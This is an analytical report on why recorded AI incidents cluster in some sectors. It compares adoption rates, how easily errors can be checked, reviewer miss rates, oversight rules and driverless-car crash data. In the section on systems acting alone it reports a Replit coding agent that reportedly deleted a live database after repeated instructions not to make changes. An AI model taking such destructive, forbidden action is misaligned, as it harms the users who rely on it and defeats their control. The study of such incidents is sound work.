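AI companies can count conversations, but they usually don't know the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that over 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to edit a brief, the conversation may therefore count as editing rather than legal work.

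A good measure of adoption also includes how often people use AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% used it daily. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, a survey of 3,503 businesses by the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often they use it and whether people oversee it. For court filings, the ideal figure would be the number of briefs lawyers drafted with AI, split by whether anyone checked the citations, but nobody publishes it.

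### Incidents compared with employment and adoption

Without counts of tasks, we can use employment multiplied by the adoption rate as a rough stand-in for exposure:

**adjusted incidents = recorded incidents ÷ (employment × adoption rate)**

Finance and insurance, for example, has about 7 million US jobs and an adoption rate of 30%. Multiplying these gives 2.1 million jobs weighted by adoption, so the sector's seven labelled incidents amount to 3.3 per million. The table shows this rate for each sector, using both the AIID's older labels and its new entries from February to July 2026. Employment figures are approximate and rounded to the nearest million.

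| Sector | US jobs (millions) | Adoption, end of 2025 | Jobs × adoption (millions) | Labelled incidents | Per million | New entries | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, including law | 11 | 33% | 3.6 | 8 | 2.2 | 11 | 3.0 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 30% | 2.1 | 7 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Health care and social assistance | 23 | 21% | 4.8 | 15 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Manufacturing | 13 | 12% | 1.6 | 3 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

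These are not real incident rates, because the AIID covers the whole world while the jobs and adoption figures are American. Most of the labelled incidents are also probably several years older than the adoption figures, and the new entries are slightly more recent. All 11 new entries for professional services concern court filings or rulings, so the true total for that sector is higher.

Professional services rank first by adoption alone, followed by finance, health care and manufacturing. When the sectors are ranked by labelled incidents, health care moves from third to first and the other three keep their order. Health care's size explains the move, since it has more than three times as many jobs as finance.

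Employment times adoption predicts the older labels quite well. If the 33 labelled incidents were divided in proportion to it, health care would have 13, professional services 10, finance 6 and manufacturing 4. The actual numbers are 15, 8, 7 and 3, and differences this small could easily be chance. But this is only weak evidence that adoption matters, because employment alone would predict 14, 7, 4 and 8, and 33 incidents are too few to confidently rule that out either.

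The new entries follow adoption much less closely. By the same calculation, professional services would have four or five of the 15, but they have 11. The gap is wider for law, which has about 1.2 million of the sector's 11 million jobs. If law firms adopt AI at the sector's average rate, legal services have about 28 new entries per million, roughly 45 times the rate in health care.

Higher adoption among lawyers can't fully account for that gap. Even if every law firm used AI, legal services would still have about nine entries per million, 15 times health care's figure. Some of the 11 entries may involve people who represented themselves. If only four involved lawyers, the figure would still be about five times health care's, though comparing four entries with health care's three is very uncertain.

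Manufacturing's lack of new entries is less surprising. The three sectors other than law have only four new entries between them, and if these were divided in proportion to jobs and adoption, manufacturing would have less than one. The older labels are harder to interpret because the comparison depends on which adoption rate we use. Manufacturing has about 60% as many labelled incidents per million as health care with Census rates, but only about a quarter as many with Ramp's.

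### Does the count grow with adoption?

In law, recorded incidents have risen much faster than adoption. Charlotin's database lists 14 US cases of lawyers citing invented material in 2024 and 207 in 2025, almost fifteen times as many. In the year to November 2025, the share of professional services workers using generative AI grew by only about 30%. Lawyers who already used AI may have started drafting many more briefs with it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

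In 2026, new cases in the database, including those from other countries and from people without lawyers, fell in each of the first three quarters, while the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 25%. Cases added later may reduce or reverse that fall. Generative AI use among manufacturing workers grew by 58% in the year to November 2025, faster than in professional services, with no visible rise in factory incidents.

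In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for frontier AI as a whole, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them. They wanted a rate like road deaths per mile driven, but nobody records an equivalent of miles for AI. They instead compared the growth of several measures of incidents and use from 2023 to 2025.

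| Measure of incidents | Growth | Measure of use | Growth | Incidents relative to use, start = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI incidents in the AIID | About 2 × | Business spending on access to AI models | 25 × | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits over frontier AI | About 3 × | Business spending on access to AI models | 25 × | 12.1% |
| Average of four incident series | 3.8 × | Weighted average of five use series | 19 × | 19.6% |
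| OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports, 2024–2025 only | 5.1 × | Daily ChatGPT messages | 5.8 × | 87.5% |

Trout and colleagues conclude that harm per use has probably fallen. Models have become more reliable on several benchmarks, and people have learned which tasks to trust them with. The result doesn't depend on any one data source. They recalculated the overall ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. The exception excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits, so it relied only on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which include very little data for 2023.

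A smaller share of harms may now be getting recorded. As AI becomes routine, reporters may ignore failures that would have made news in 2023. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing under-reporting in the AIID outweighs the effect of greater public interest in AI.

Lawsuits per dollar of spending fell to about 12% of their 2023 level. For under-reporting to explain all of that fall, the chance that a harm led to a recorded lawsuit must have dropped by a factor of about eight. If that chance only halved, harm per dollar still fell by about three-quarters. An eightfold drop in two years seems unlikely for lawsuits, since courts keep records whether or not reporters are interested. Under-reporting could explain more of the AIID's figures, which rely on press coverage.

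A bigger problem is that spending is a poor measure of exposure. Trout and colleagues note that most of the incidents they counted involve consumers, whose use of ChatGPT does not appear in businesses' spending on AI models. Some lawsuits, such as copyright suits over training data, can also arise even if a model has hardly any users. And because people often sue months or years after a harm, many of the lawsuits over AI use in 2025 had yet to be filed.

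The OpenAI comparison avoids some of these problems because both measures come from the same company. It shows a drop of only 12.5%, though over one year rather than two. This drop is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have got better at detecting violations, which would hide a larger improvement, and because its figures include harmful content that it removed before anyone was hurt.

The number of lawsuits also depends on the source. After removing duplicates and cases about older kinds of AI, Trout and colleagues counted 173 lawsuits over the three years. They also cite a count of about 800 AI lawsuits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% from 2024. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% that year, so by this count lawsuits per dollar fell by at least 40%. That is still a large drop, but smaller than the average of about 65% a year in their main comparison.

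Harmful incidents per use have therefore probably fallen, though these data can't establish by how much. Fewer incidents per use need not mean less damage, because the ratios give the same weight to a customer suing over a refund that a chatbot invented as to parents suing over the death of a child. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

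## Do recorded incidents follow the structure of the task?

Sectors differ in how much they use AI and in what they use it for. An invented case in a court brief is easy to check, and the opposing side gains by checking it, whereas an insurer's decision to delay a claim is much harder to check from outside. Differences like this explain much of legal services' lead in the newest counts, but little of the order of the other four sectors.

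### Five features of a task

| Feature | Effect on harm | Effect on recording |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking the output | If checking is cheap, users catch more errors in time | Outsiders can also prove an error more easily afterwards |
| Motive to check | A careful reader stops errors before they do damage | Someone who gains from exposing an error will report it |
| Whether the error can be undone | A permanent error does more damage | People often fix a reversible error without telling anyone |
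| Number of people one error reaches | More people suffer from the same mistake | Each person's share may be too small to notice, and all of them may share one database entry |
| Whether a person or the system acts | Without a review, every error takes effect | AI's role is clearer if no person made the final decision |

When AI's work is easy to check, its errors can cause less harm but produce more recorded incidents. Suppose AI makes 1,000 errors in citing cases and 1,000 in summarising patients' notes. Lawyers catch 900 of the bad citations before filing, and outsiders discover and record half of the remaining 100. Doctors catch only 300 of the bad summaries, and outsiders discover and record 1% of the remaining 700. Law then has 100 harms and 50 recorded incidents, while healthcare has 700 harms and seven recorded incidents.

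### Invented references in academic papers

Scientists, consultants and civil servants also cite sources that AI made up. Their task resembles the lawyer's, but different people read the result, so comparing these professions is a good way to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the sector.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of typos or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and treated the increase since then as a sign of AI use. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology site, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued through December, the four collections they studied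 gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Journal editors and reviewers missed most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their later journal versions and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. Moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, let through an estimated 79%, though they don't systematically check reference lists.

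An audit published in *The Lancet* also found that publishers rarely act on these errors. It identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 medical papers, and publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of those papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. The share of papers with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026 (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026)).

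The two studies differ on the scale of the problem. For PubMed Central, the medical archive that both examined, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in just over three years. The audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number (Badalova and Mayr, 2026, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*), and many invented references probably have neither.

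Software can check references cheaply, so its cost is not what stops journals from checking them. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. They found that roughly one in 20 papers at two major computing conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably invented.

The four cents does not include the time people need to confirm the results. Badalova and Mayr tested the same software, RefChecker, on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. It found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so an editor would have to look up 68 references to confirm 32 problems. That is still manageable. In 2026, the organisers of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, combined software with expert checks, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent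 work, and rejected them.

Reviewers have much less reason than opposing lawyers to check references, because finding a fake one may win a lawyer the case but usually gains a reviewer nothing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Whether an invented reference comes to light therefore seems to depend more on the checker's motive than on the effort of checking. We don't know how many fake cases opposing lawyers miss, so a similar audit of court briefs would make the comparison firmer.

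Zhao and colleagues argue that legal filings, government reports and clinical notes probably have more errors than scientific papers, and that those errors are harder to detect. They are probably right about clinical notes, which have no index of correct answers. Their argument is weaker for invented US cases, because anyone can check for free whether a case exists.

Their data also help to explain why small law firms have so many recorded incidents. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of invented references than papers by larger teams. The same software checked every paper, so closer scrutiny of small teams can't explain the difference. Small law firms may likewise make more of these errors because fewer colleagues read each draft, so their better-equipped opponents may be only part of the explanation.

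### Deloitte and other published reports

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report cost A$440,000, and the department published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor there. He told the Associated Press (2025) that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors, including a made-up quotation attributed to a federal judge, and alerted the media.

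Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that a journalist contacted the department on 22 August, and that it asked Deloitte to respond the same day. Deloitte later acknowledged using generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and said this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes without disclosing that AI had caused them, and asked the firm to refund the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee.

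Deloitte agreed to repay the instalment and corrected the report, but kept its findings and recommendations. So as far as we know, the harm was mostly to the department's finances and reputation. But at least one error was more serious than a faulty footnote. The report cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under a false title, to support a design principle. According to the journalist's email, the real article argued against strict conditions on welfare.

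Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before publication. Rudge caught them afterwards because he knew the field well enough to doubt a title on sight. If a private company had commissioned the review, he would probably never have read it.

Outsiders also found the errors in other consultants' reports. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of 45 citations in a KPMG report were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). GPTZero also found that 16 of the 27 sources in an EY Canada report were fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages (Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*). GPTZero gains publicity from such discoveries, so it has some of an opposing lawyer's motive to look for errors.

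Governments have had the same problem. At least six of the 67 academic citations in South Africa's draft AI policy did not exist, and one report from the EU's cybersecurity agency had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. Techdirt reports that Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of court cases, flagged the South African citations with software he had built to find fakes. South Africa's cabinet had already approved the policy.

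### Two tasks in one sector

Deloitte also used AI in two ways on the same project, and outsiders could check only one of them. Anyone with a search engine could check the citations, but checking the AI's analysis of the department's code would have required access to the code, and the AI tools ran on the department's own systems. The public found errors only in the citations and the summary of the court case. The code analysis may have been sound, but Rudge could not have found a mistake in it from the published report.

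A consultancy's published reports and its private advice differ in the same way. According to National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*, EY said its withdrawn study was not connected to client work. A client may rely more heavily on a private report with the same mistakes, but GPTZero can't scan that report.

The same contrast exists in law between briefs and contracts. Opposing counsel checks a brief for errors within weeks, while a clause that AI overlooked in a contract may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Even then, the error would not qualify for Charlotin's database. Contract errors could easily cost more in total, because a single clause can decide who pays for a failed deal.

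Similarly, insurance customers are more likely to notice a denied claim than a fraud flag. The insurer tells them about a denial, but a flag may show up only as a delay, which they have little reason to investigate if the insurer eventually pays. Of the four lawsuits over insurers' software discussed earlier, three concern denials and one concerns extra scrutiny. This matches the prediction from the five features, but four prominent cases are weak evidence, and denials may also lead to more lawsuits because they often involve more money.

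### How well do people catch AI errors?

Many organisations rely on a person to review AI output, but experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these results may not carry over to a real product.

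Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients also missed about two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not handle the errors properly, which suggests that only about 20 doctors took part.

If the same miss rate applied to 10,000 drafts, of which 5% had errors, doctors would send about 330 of the 500 faulty drafts. Human review would stop only about a third of the errors, and the other 330 drafts would look as though a doctor had written them.

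Errors are easier to spot when they are large. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

How well people check AI output also depends on how much effort it takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

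Motive can still matter a lot in court despite the result for bonuses, because an opposing lawyer has more at stake than a small bonus and does not start by treating the brief as a helpful suggestion. The opposing lawyer is closer to the sceptics in the experiment, who did better. Lawyers checking their own AI drafts are doing a different job from lawyers checking an opponent's brief, even if the citations are identical.

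People may also do better if they make up their own minds before seeing an AI system's answer. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this in an identification task. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy West Point. These rates are much lower than the miss rates in the medical studies, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the order of the steps alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites other research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI, and in which explanations helped only when checking the answer was easier than working it out.

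Clinical summaries are a worrying case because checking one properly means reading the records it was meant to replace. A lawyer, by contrast, can check whether a cited case exists without rereading the whole brief.

### When the system acts alone

An AI agent can act before anyone reviews its decision. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues include this failure in their agent registry. The registry has 38 failures in which a generative AI agent took an action itself and no attacker triggered the failure, and 34 of them did real harm.

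The registry is weak evidence that more autonomous systems are more dangerous. Real harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants, 8% of those about systems that need approval, 24% of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. However, most records about assistants come from security researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, and removing the demonstrations and security disclosures almost eliminates the gap.

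| | Assistants | Fully autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 59 |
| With real harm | 7 (8%) | 32 (54%) |
| Attacks and failures in actual use | 7 | 33 |
| With real harm | 6 (86%) | 30 (91%) |

This does not show that autonomy is safe, because events in actual use usually enter the registry when something has gone wrong, so the harm share is high for every kind of system. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to know how many tasks each kind of system completed. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, although they are open about these limits.

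An error is still likely to do more harm when nobody reviews the action. How much more depends on how good the review would have been and whether the action can be undone. A company can restore a deleted database in an afternoon if it has a recent backup, but may otherwise lose years of work. The registry can't show how often each happens, because public reports rarely include whether the damage was reversible.

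Autonomy also has mixed effects on recording. If an agent deletes a database, the owner will notice quickly and may have a log of the agent's commands, but the public may never see that log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that incident databases usually lack the private information needed to find a cause, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request.

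### How much of the sector pattern does this explain?

Cost and motive seem to matter most for recording, so the table applies them to one common use of AI in each sector.

| Use of AI | Can an outsider check it cheaply? | Who gains by exposing an error? | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting court briefs | Yes | The opponent | Thousands of court cases |
| Summarising patients' records | No | Rarely anyone | Very few |
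| Deciding insurance claims | No | The customer | A few large lawsuits |
| Scoring loan applicants | No | Refused applicants, if they can find out | A few regulatory cases |
| Inspecting factory parts | No | The buyer, after a part fails | Almost none |

Recorded incidents match the structure of the task well for legal briefs, the only task where errors are easy to check and a reader gains by exposing them. These two features and the growth in AI drafting probably account for most of law's lead in the newest counts. The older sector labels do not show the same lead, probably because many of the incidents they cover happened before lawyers used chatbots to write briefs.

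The fit is weaker for the other four sectors. They all lack an easy outside check, so we can't use the table to explain much about their order. We also knew the counts when we chose which features to emphasise. With five features and only five sectors, we could easily explain almost any ranking. A better test would score many tasks before looking at their incident records, then see whether the scores predicted those records.

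The motive to check often comes from the sector rather than the task. A scientist and a lawyer can use the same chatbot to write a list of references, but only the lawyer has an opponent who is paid to attack it. If journals paid a reward for each fake reference found, many more would come to light, even though the scientist's task had not changed. If task structure is defined strictly, so that it excludes motive, the comparison of invented references is evidence against task structure as the main explanation for where incidents are recorded.

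The number of people affected and whether the damage is permanent also don't reliably predict whether an incident gets recorded. A biased lending model can affect thousands of applicants without producing a single complaint that mentions AI, and a patient sent home too early can't get the missed care back even if the insurer later pays. An invented case cited in a court filing usually affects one lawsuit, and the court can strike it out, but it is far more likely to become a public record.

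## Does closer oversight raise or lower the count?

Closer oversight can raise or lower the count. If a regulator makes hospitals test AI before they use it, fewer patients should get hurt, which lowers the number of recorded incidents. If the regulator also makes hospitals report injuries, more of the injuries that still happen become known, which raises the number.

Suppose a state starts to inspect clinics that use AI to read scans, and publishes every failure its inspectors find.

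| | Before inspections | After inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 100 | 50 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 15 |

Harm halves, but the chance of recording it triples, so the count rises by 50%. Anyone who looked only at the count would think the clinics had become more dangerous. In general, the count rises if the chance of recording harm grows by a larger factor than the harm shrinks.

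Now suppose a neighbouring state runs the same inspections but keeps the findings confidential. Harm also falls from 100 to 50, but the recording probability stays at 10%, so the count drops to 5. Clinics in the two states are equally safe, yet the state that publishes its findings has three times as many recorded incidents. What a regulator publishes can therefore affect the count as much as how strict the regulator is.

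### The rules in the five sectors

The table summarises the main US rules.

| Sector | Testing required before use | Duty to report failures | Inspection | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | None for AI tools, but lawyers must check what they file | Lawyers must correct false statements to a court | No routine inspection, but judges and opponents read filings | Clients can sue for malpractice if the error cost them something |
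| Healthcare | FDA clearance for devices, none for much hospital software | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, for devices only | The FDA inspects device makers | Patients can sue doctors, hospitals and manufacturers |
| Insurance | No general approval of AI tools, though many states review pricing | No duty specific to AI | State examiners can ask for records on AI | Customers can sue for breach of contract or discrimination |
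| Finance | Regulators advise banks to validate models, but can't enforce the advice | Serious security breaches, within 36 hours | Regular bank examinations, with mostly confidential findings | Borrowers can sue for discrimination if they can find evidence |
| Manufacturing | No official approval of factory robots | Deaths and severe injuries at work | Workplace inspections, often after an accident | Workers can rarely sue their employer, but may sue the robot's maker |

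Lawyers face few requirements before they use AI, but very public consequences afterwards. No rule requires anyone to test an AI drafting tool first. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, do require lawyers to be competent, to supervise work done for them and to be honest with the court. A lawyer who discovers a false statement of law in a brief has to correct it.

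Oversight varies more within a hospital than between some sectors, because the FDA's rules cover software that marks tumours on scans but not a note-taking tool. If each product harmed ten patients, the public record would probably contain more about the scan software, even though it went through more checks.

New oversight of AI at US insurers could uncover many problems, but few would reach a public database because insurers' answers to examiners are normally confidential. The NAIC, the national association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it. In it, regulators remind insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, ask them to keep a written programme for managing AI, and list records that examiners may request, such as tests for errors and bias. In the NAIC's surveys, 88% of car insurers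 said they used AI or planned to use or explore it, and 84% of health insurers said they already used it. In 2026, states began to pilot the NAIC's evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires about how many AI systems an insurer has, how it governs them and which carry the most risk.

American factories do not need official approval for a new robot. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has general rules on guarding machines and locking off their power, but no standard specifically for robots. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will require manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety systems that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. This rule could cover a monitor that learns to detect people near a robot, but it would not cover a camera that checks parts for cracks, because the camera protects the product rather than the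 worker.

### Bank supervision in 2026

Banks face the most inspection of the five sectors, but their rules on models became looser in 2026. In April, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, but sets no enforceable standards, and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) issues the same guidance to the banks it supervises. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

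The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover a rule like Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without a green card, even at a large bank.

Bank examiners have started to ask more about AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that regulators were raising it in routine examinations. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had received a list of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group that month. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping up efforts to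 contain AI risks.

The OCC (2026) has published a separate framework for its examiners on generative AI and agents, which uses the government's new term "Super Intelligence". It suggests that banks control a system more tightly when a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, monitoring and human approval, but examiners may use their judgement in applying it.

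More questions from bank examiners don't necessarily lead to more correction. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism. The senator argues they could obstruct needed oversight of AI-related risks.

The main compulsory report also misses many AI failures. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) explains that banks must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. A lending model that treats one group of applicants unfairly would not normally trigger that rule, and the regulator does not routinely publish the reports it receives.

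### Strict oversight and public oversight

Sectors with stricter oversight do not consistently have more or fewer recorded incidents. Banks are inspected often and have few recorded AI failures. Hospital note-taking tools get little oversight and also have few, while law has many even though its tools are not tested.

The incident counts fit better with how public the oversight is than with how close it is. Courts publish decisions about invented citations, and the FDA publishes device reports. Bank and insurance examiners keep most of their findings private, and nobody has to report errors in hospital notes. Factory injuries do reach public records, but those records rarely show whether AI was involved.

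With only five sectors, this pattern is suggestive at best. Court filings are also easy to check, so part of law's lead would remain even if courts published less. Comparing medical devices with other hospital software is more informative because both are used with similar patients in the same buildings, although the two kinds of software do different jobs.

The number of new AI laws is a poor measure of oversight in these sectors. US states adopted 280 AI-related bills in 2026, according to figures in Claims Journal, but deepfakes were the most common subject of enacted AI laws. Such laws may reduce fraud or harassment without changing how a hospital tests its software.

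### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines testing before use with compulsory incident reports. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

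The list does not match the pattern of recorded incidents. It covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not the tools lawyers use to draft briefs, which account for thousands of court cases. It also omits software that flags home insurance claims for extra checks, as State Farm's allegedly did. Legislators chose uses that could affect people's health, safety or basic rights, which seems a better guide to where harm might occur than a count of past incidents.

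Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For most of the listed uses, they can assess their own compliance. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

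Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports involving the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. They also argue that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The Act could therefore make European AI safer, and give regulators a much better picture of AI failures, without adding much to the public databases.

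American state laws on incident reporting are narrower. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require public disclosure. A hospital whose AI tool misses a diagnosis would not have to report it under either law.

### Driverless cars

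Driverless cars are a useful comparison because US companies must report their crashes and one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. Researchers can therefore separate exposure, harm and recording far better than in the five sectors.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to start reporting crashes in June 2021, and amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The early versions covered even trivial contact between a driverless car and another object. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. It reports less severe crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The maximum fine is $27,874 per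 violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The insurance industry's road safety institute, IIHS, used these reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events on private property, crashes while a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. That left 736 crashes across several companies.

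Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. At least two had to agree, and they discussed cases where no two agreed. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, met this standard, including those marked "maybe".

The paper lists 372 crashes, 64 of which passed the test, over about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel. These figures give the rates below.

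| Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo, all reported crashes in the sample | 7.4 |
| Waymo, crashes a person would probably report to the police | 1.3 |
| Human drivers, crashes reported to the police | 4.1 |

Waymo's cars appear to crash 1.8 times as often as people in the raw reports, but they crash 68% less often on the like-for-like measure. Stricter reporting multiplied Waymo's recorded crashes by almost six, the same effect as in the invented example but with larger numbers.

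The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but only a large error would reverse it. For Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers, 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected, or 45%, would have to pass the test. Across all the companies, 16% of rejected crashes had some police involvement. Adding back that share of Waymo's rejected crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

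The comparison covers only the cities where Waymo operated and excludes freeways. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, and there were too few crashes in Austin to judge. Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car, so fewer people were there to get hurt, which helps explain why its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo has published a newer analysis covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The company assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raised the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

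These adjustments matter most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 from police reports for the wider urban area. The size of the safety gain in San Francisco is quite uncertain as a result. Both analyses use Waymo's own mileage figures, so the IIHS study is not a fully independent check.

### Can crash reports prevent crashes?

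Waymo's low crash rate does not show that compulsory reporting made its cars safer. The company has its own reasons to avoid crashes, and no similar group of driverless cars was exempt from the rule. The data show how many records the rule adds, but not how many crashes it prevents.

One recent case shows how reports can lead to prevention. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a driverless car company, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for slow ones. Three months later Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. The recall probably prevented some crashes, though nobody has measured how many.

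Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen steadily. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that this makes it impossible to know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash. The same problem would arise if hospitals had to report AI errors but not how often they used AI.

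Compulsory reporting also captures a larger share of incidents at some companies than at others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. Most cars with partial automation belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. For the same reason, factories and hospitals that log their AI's output would look worse than less careful ones.

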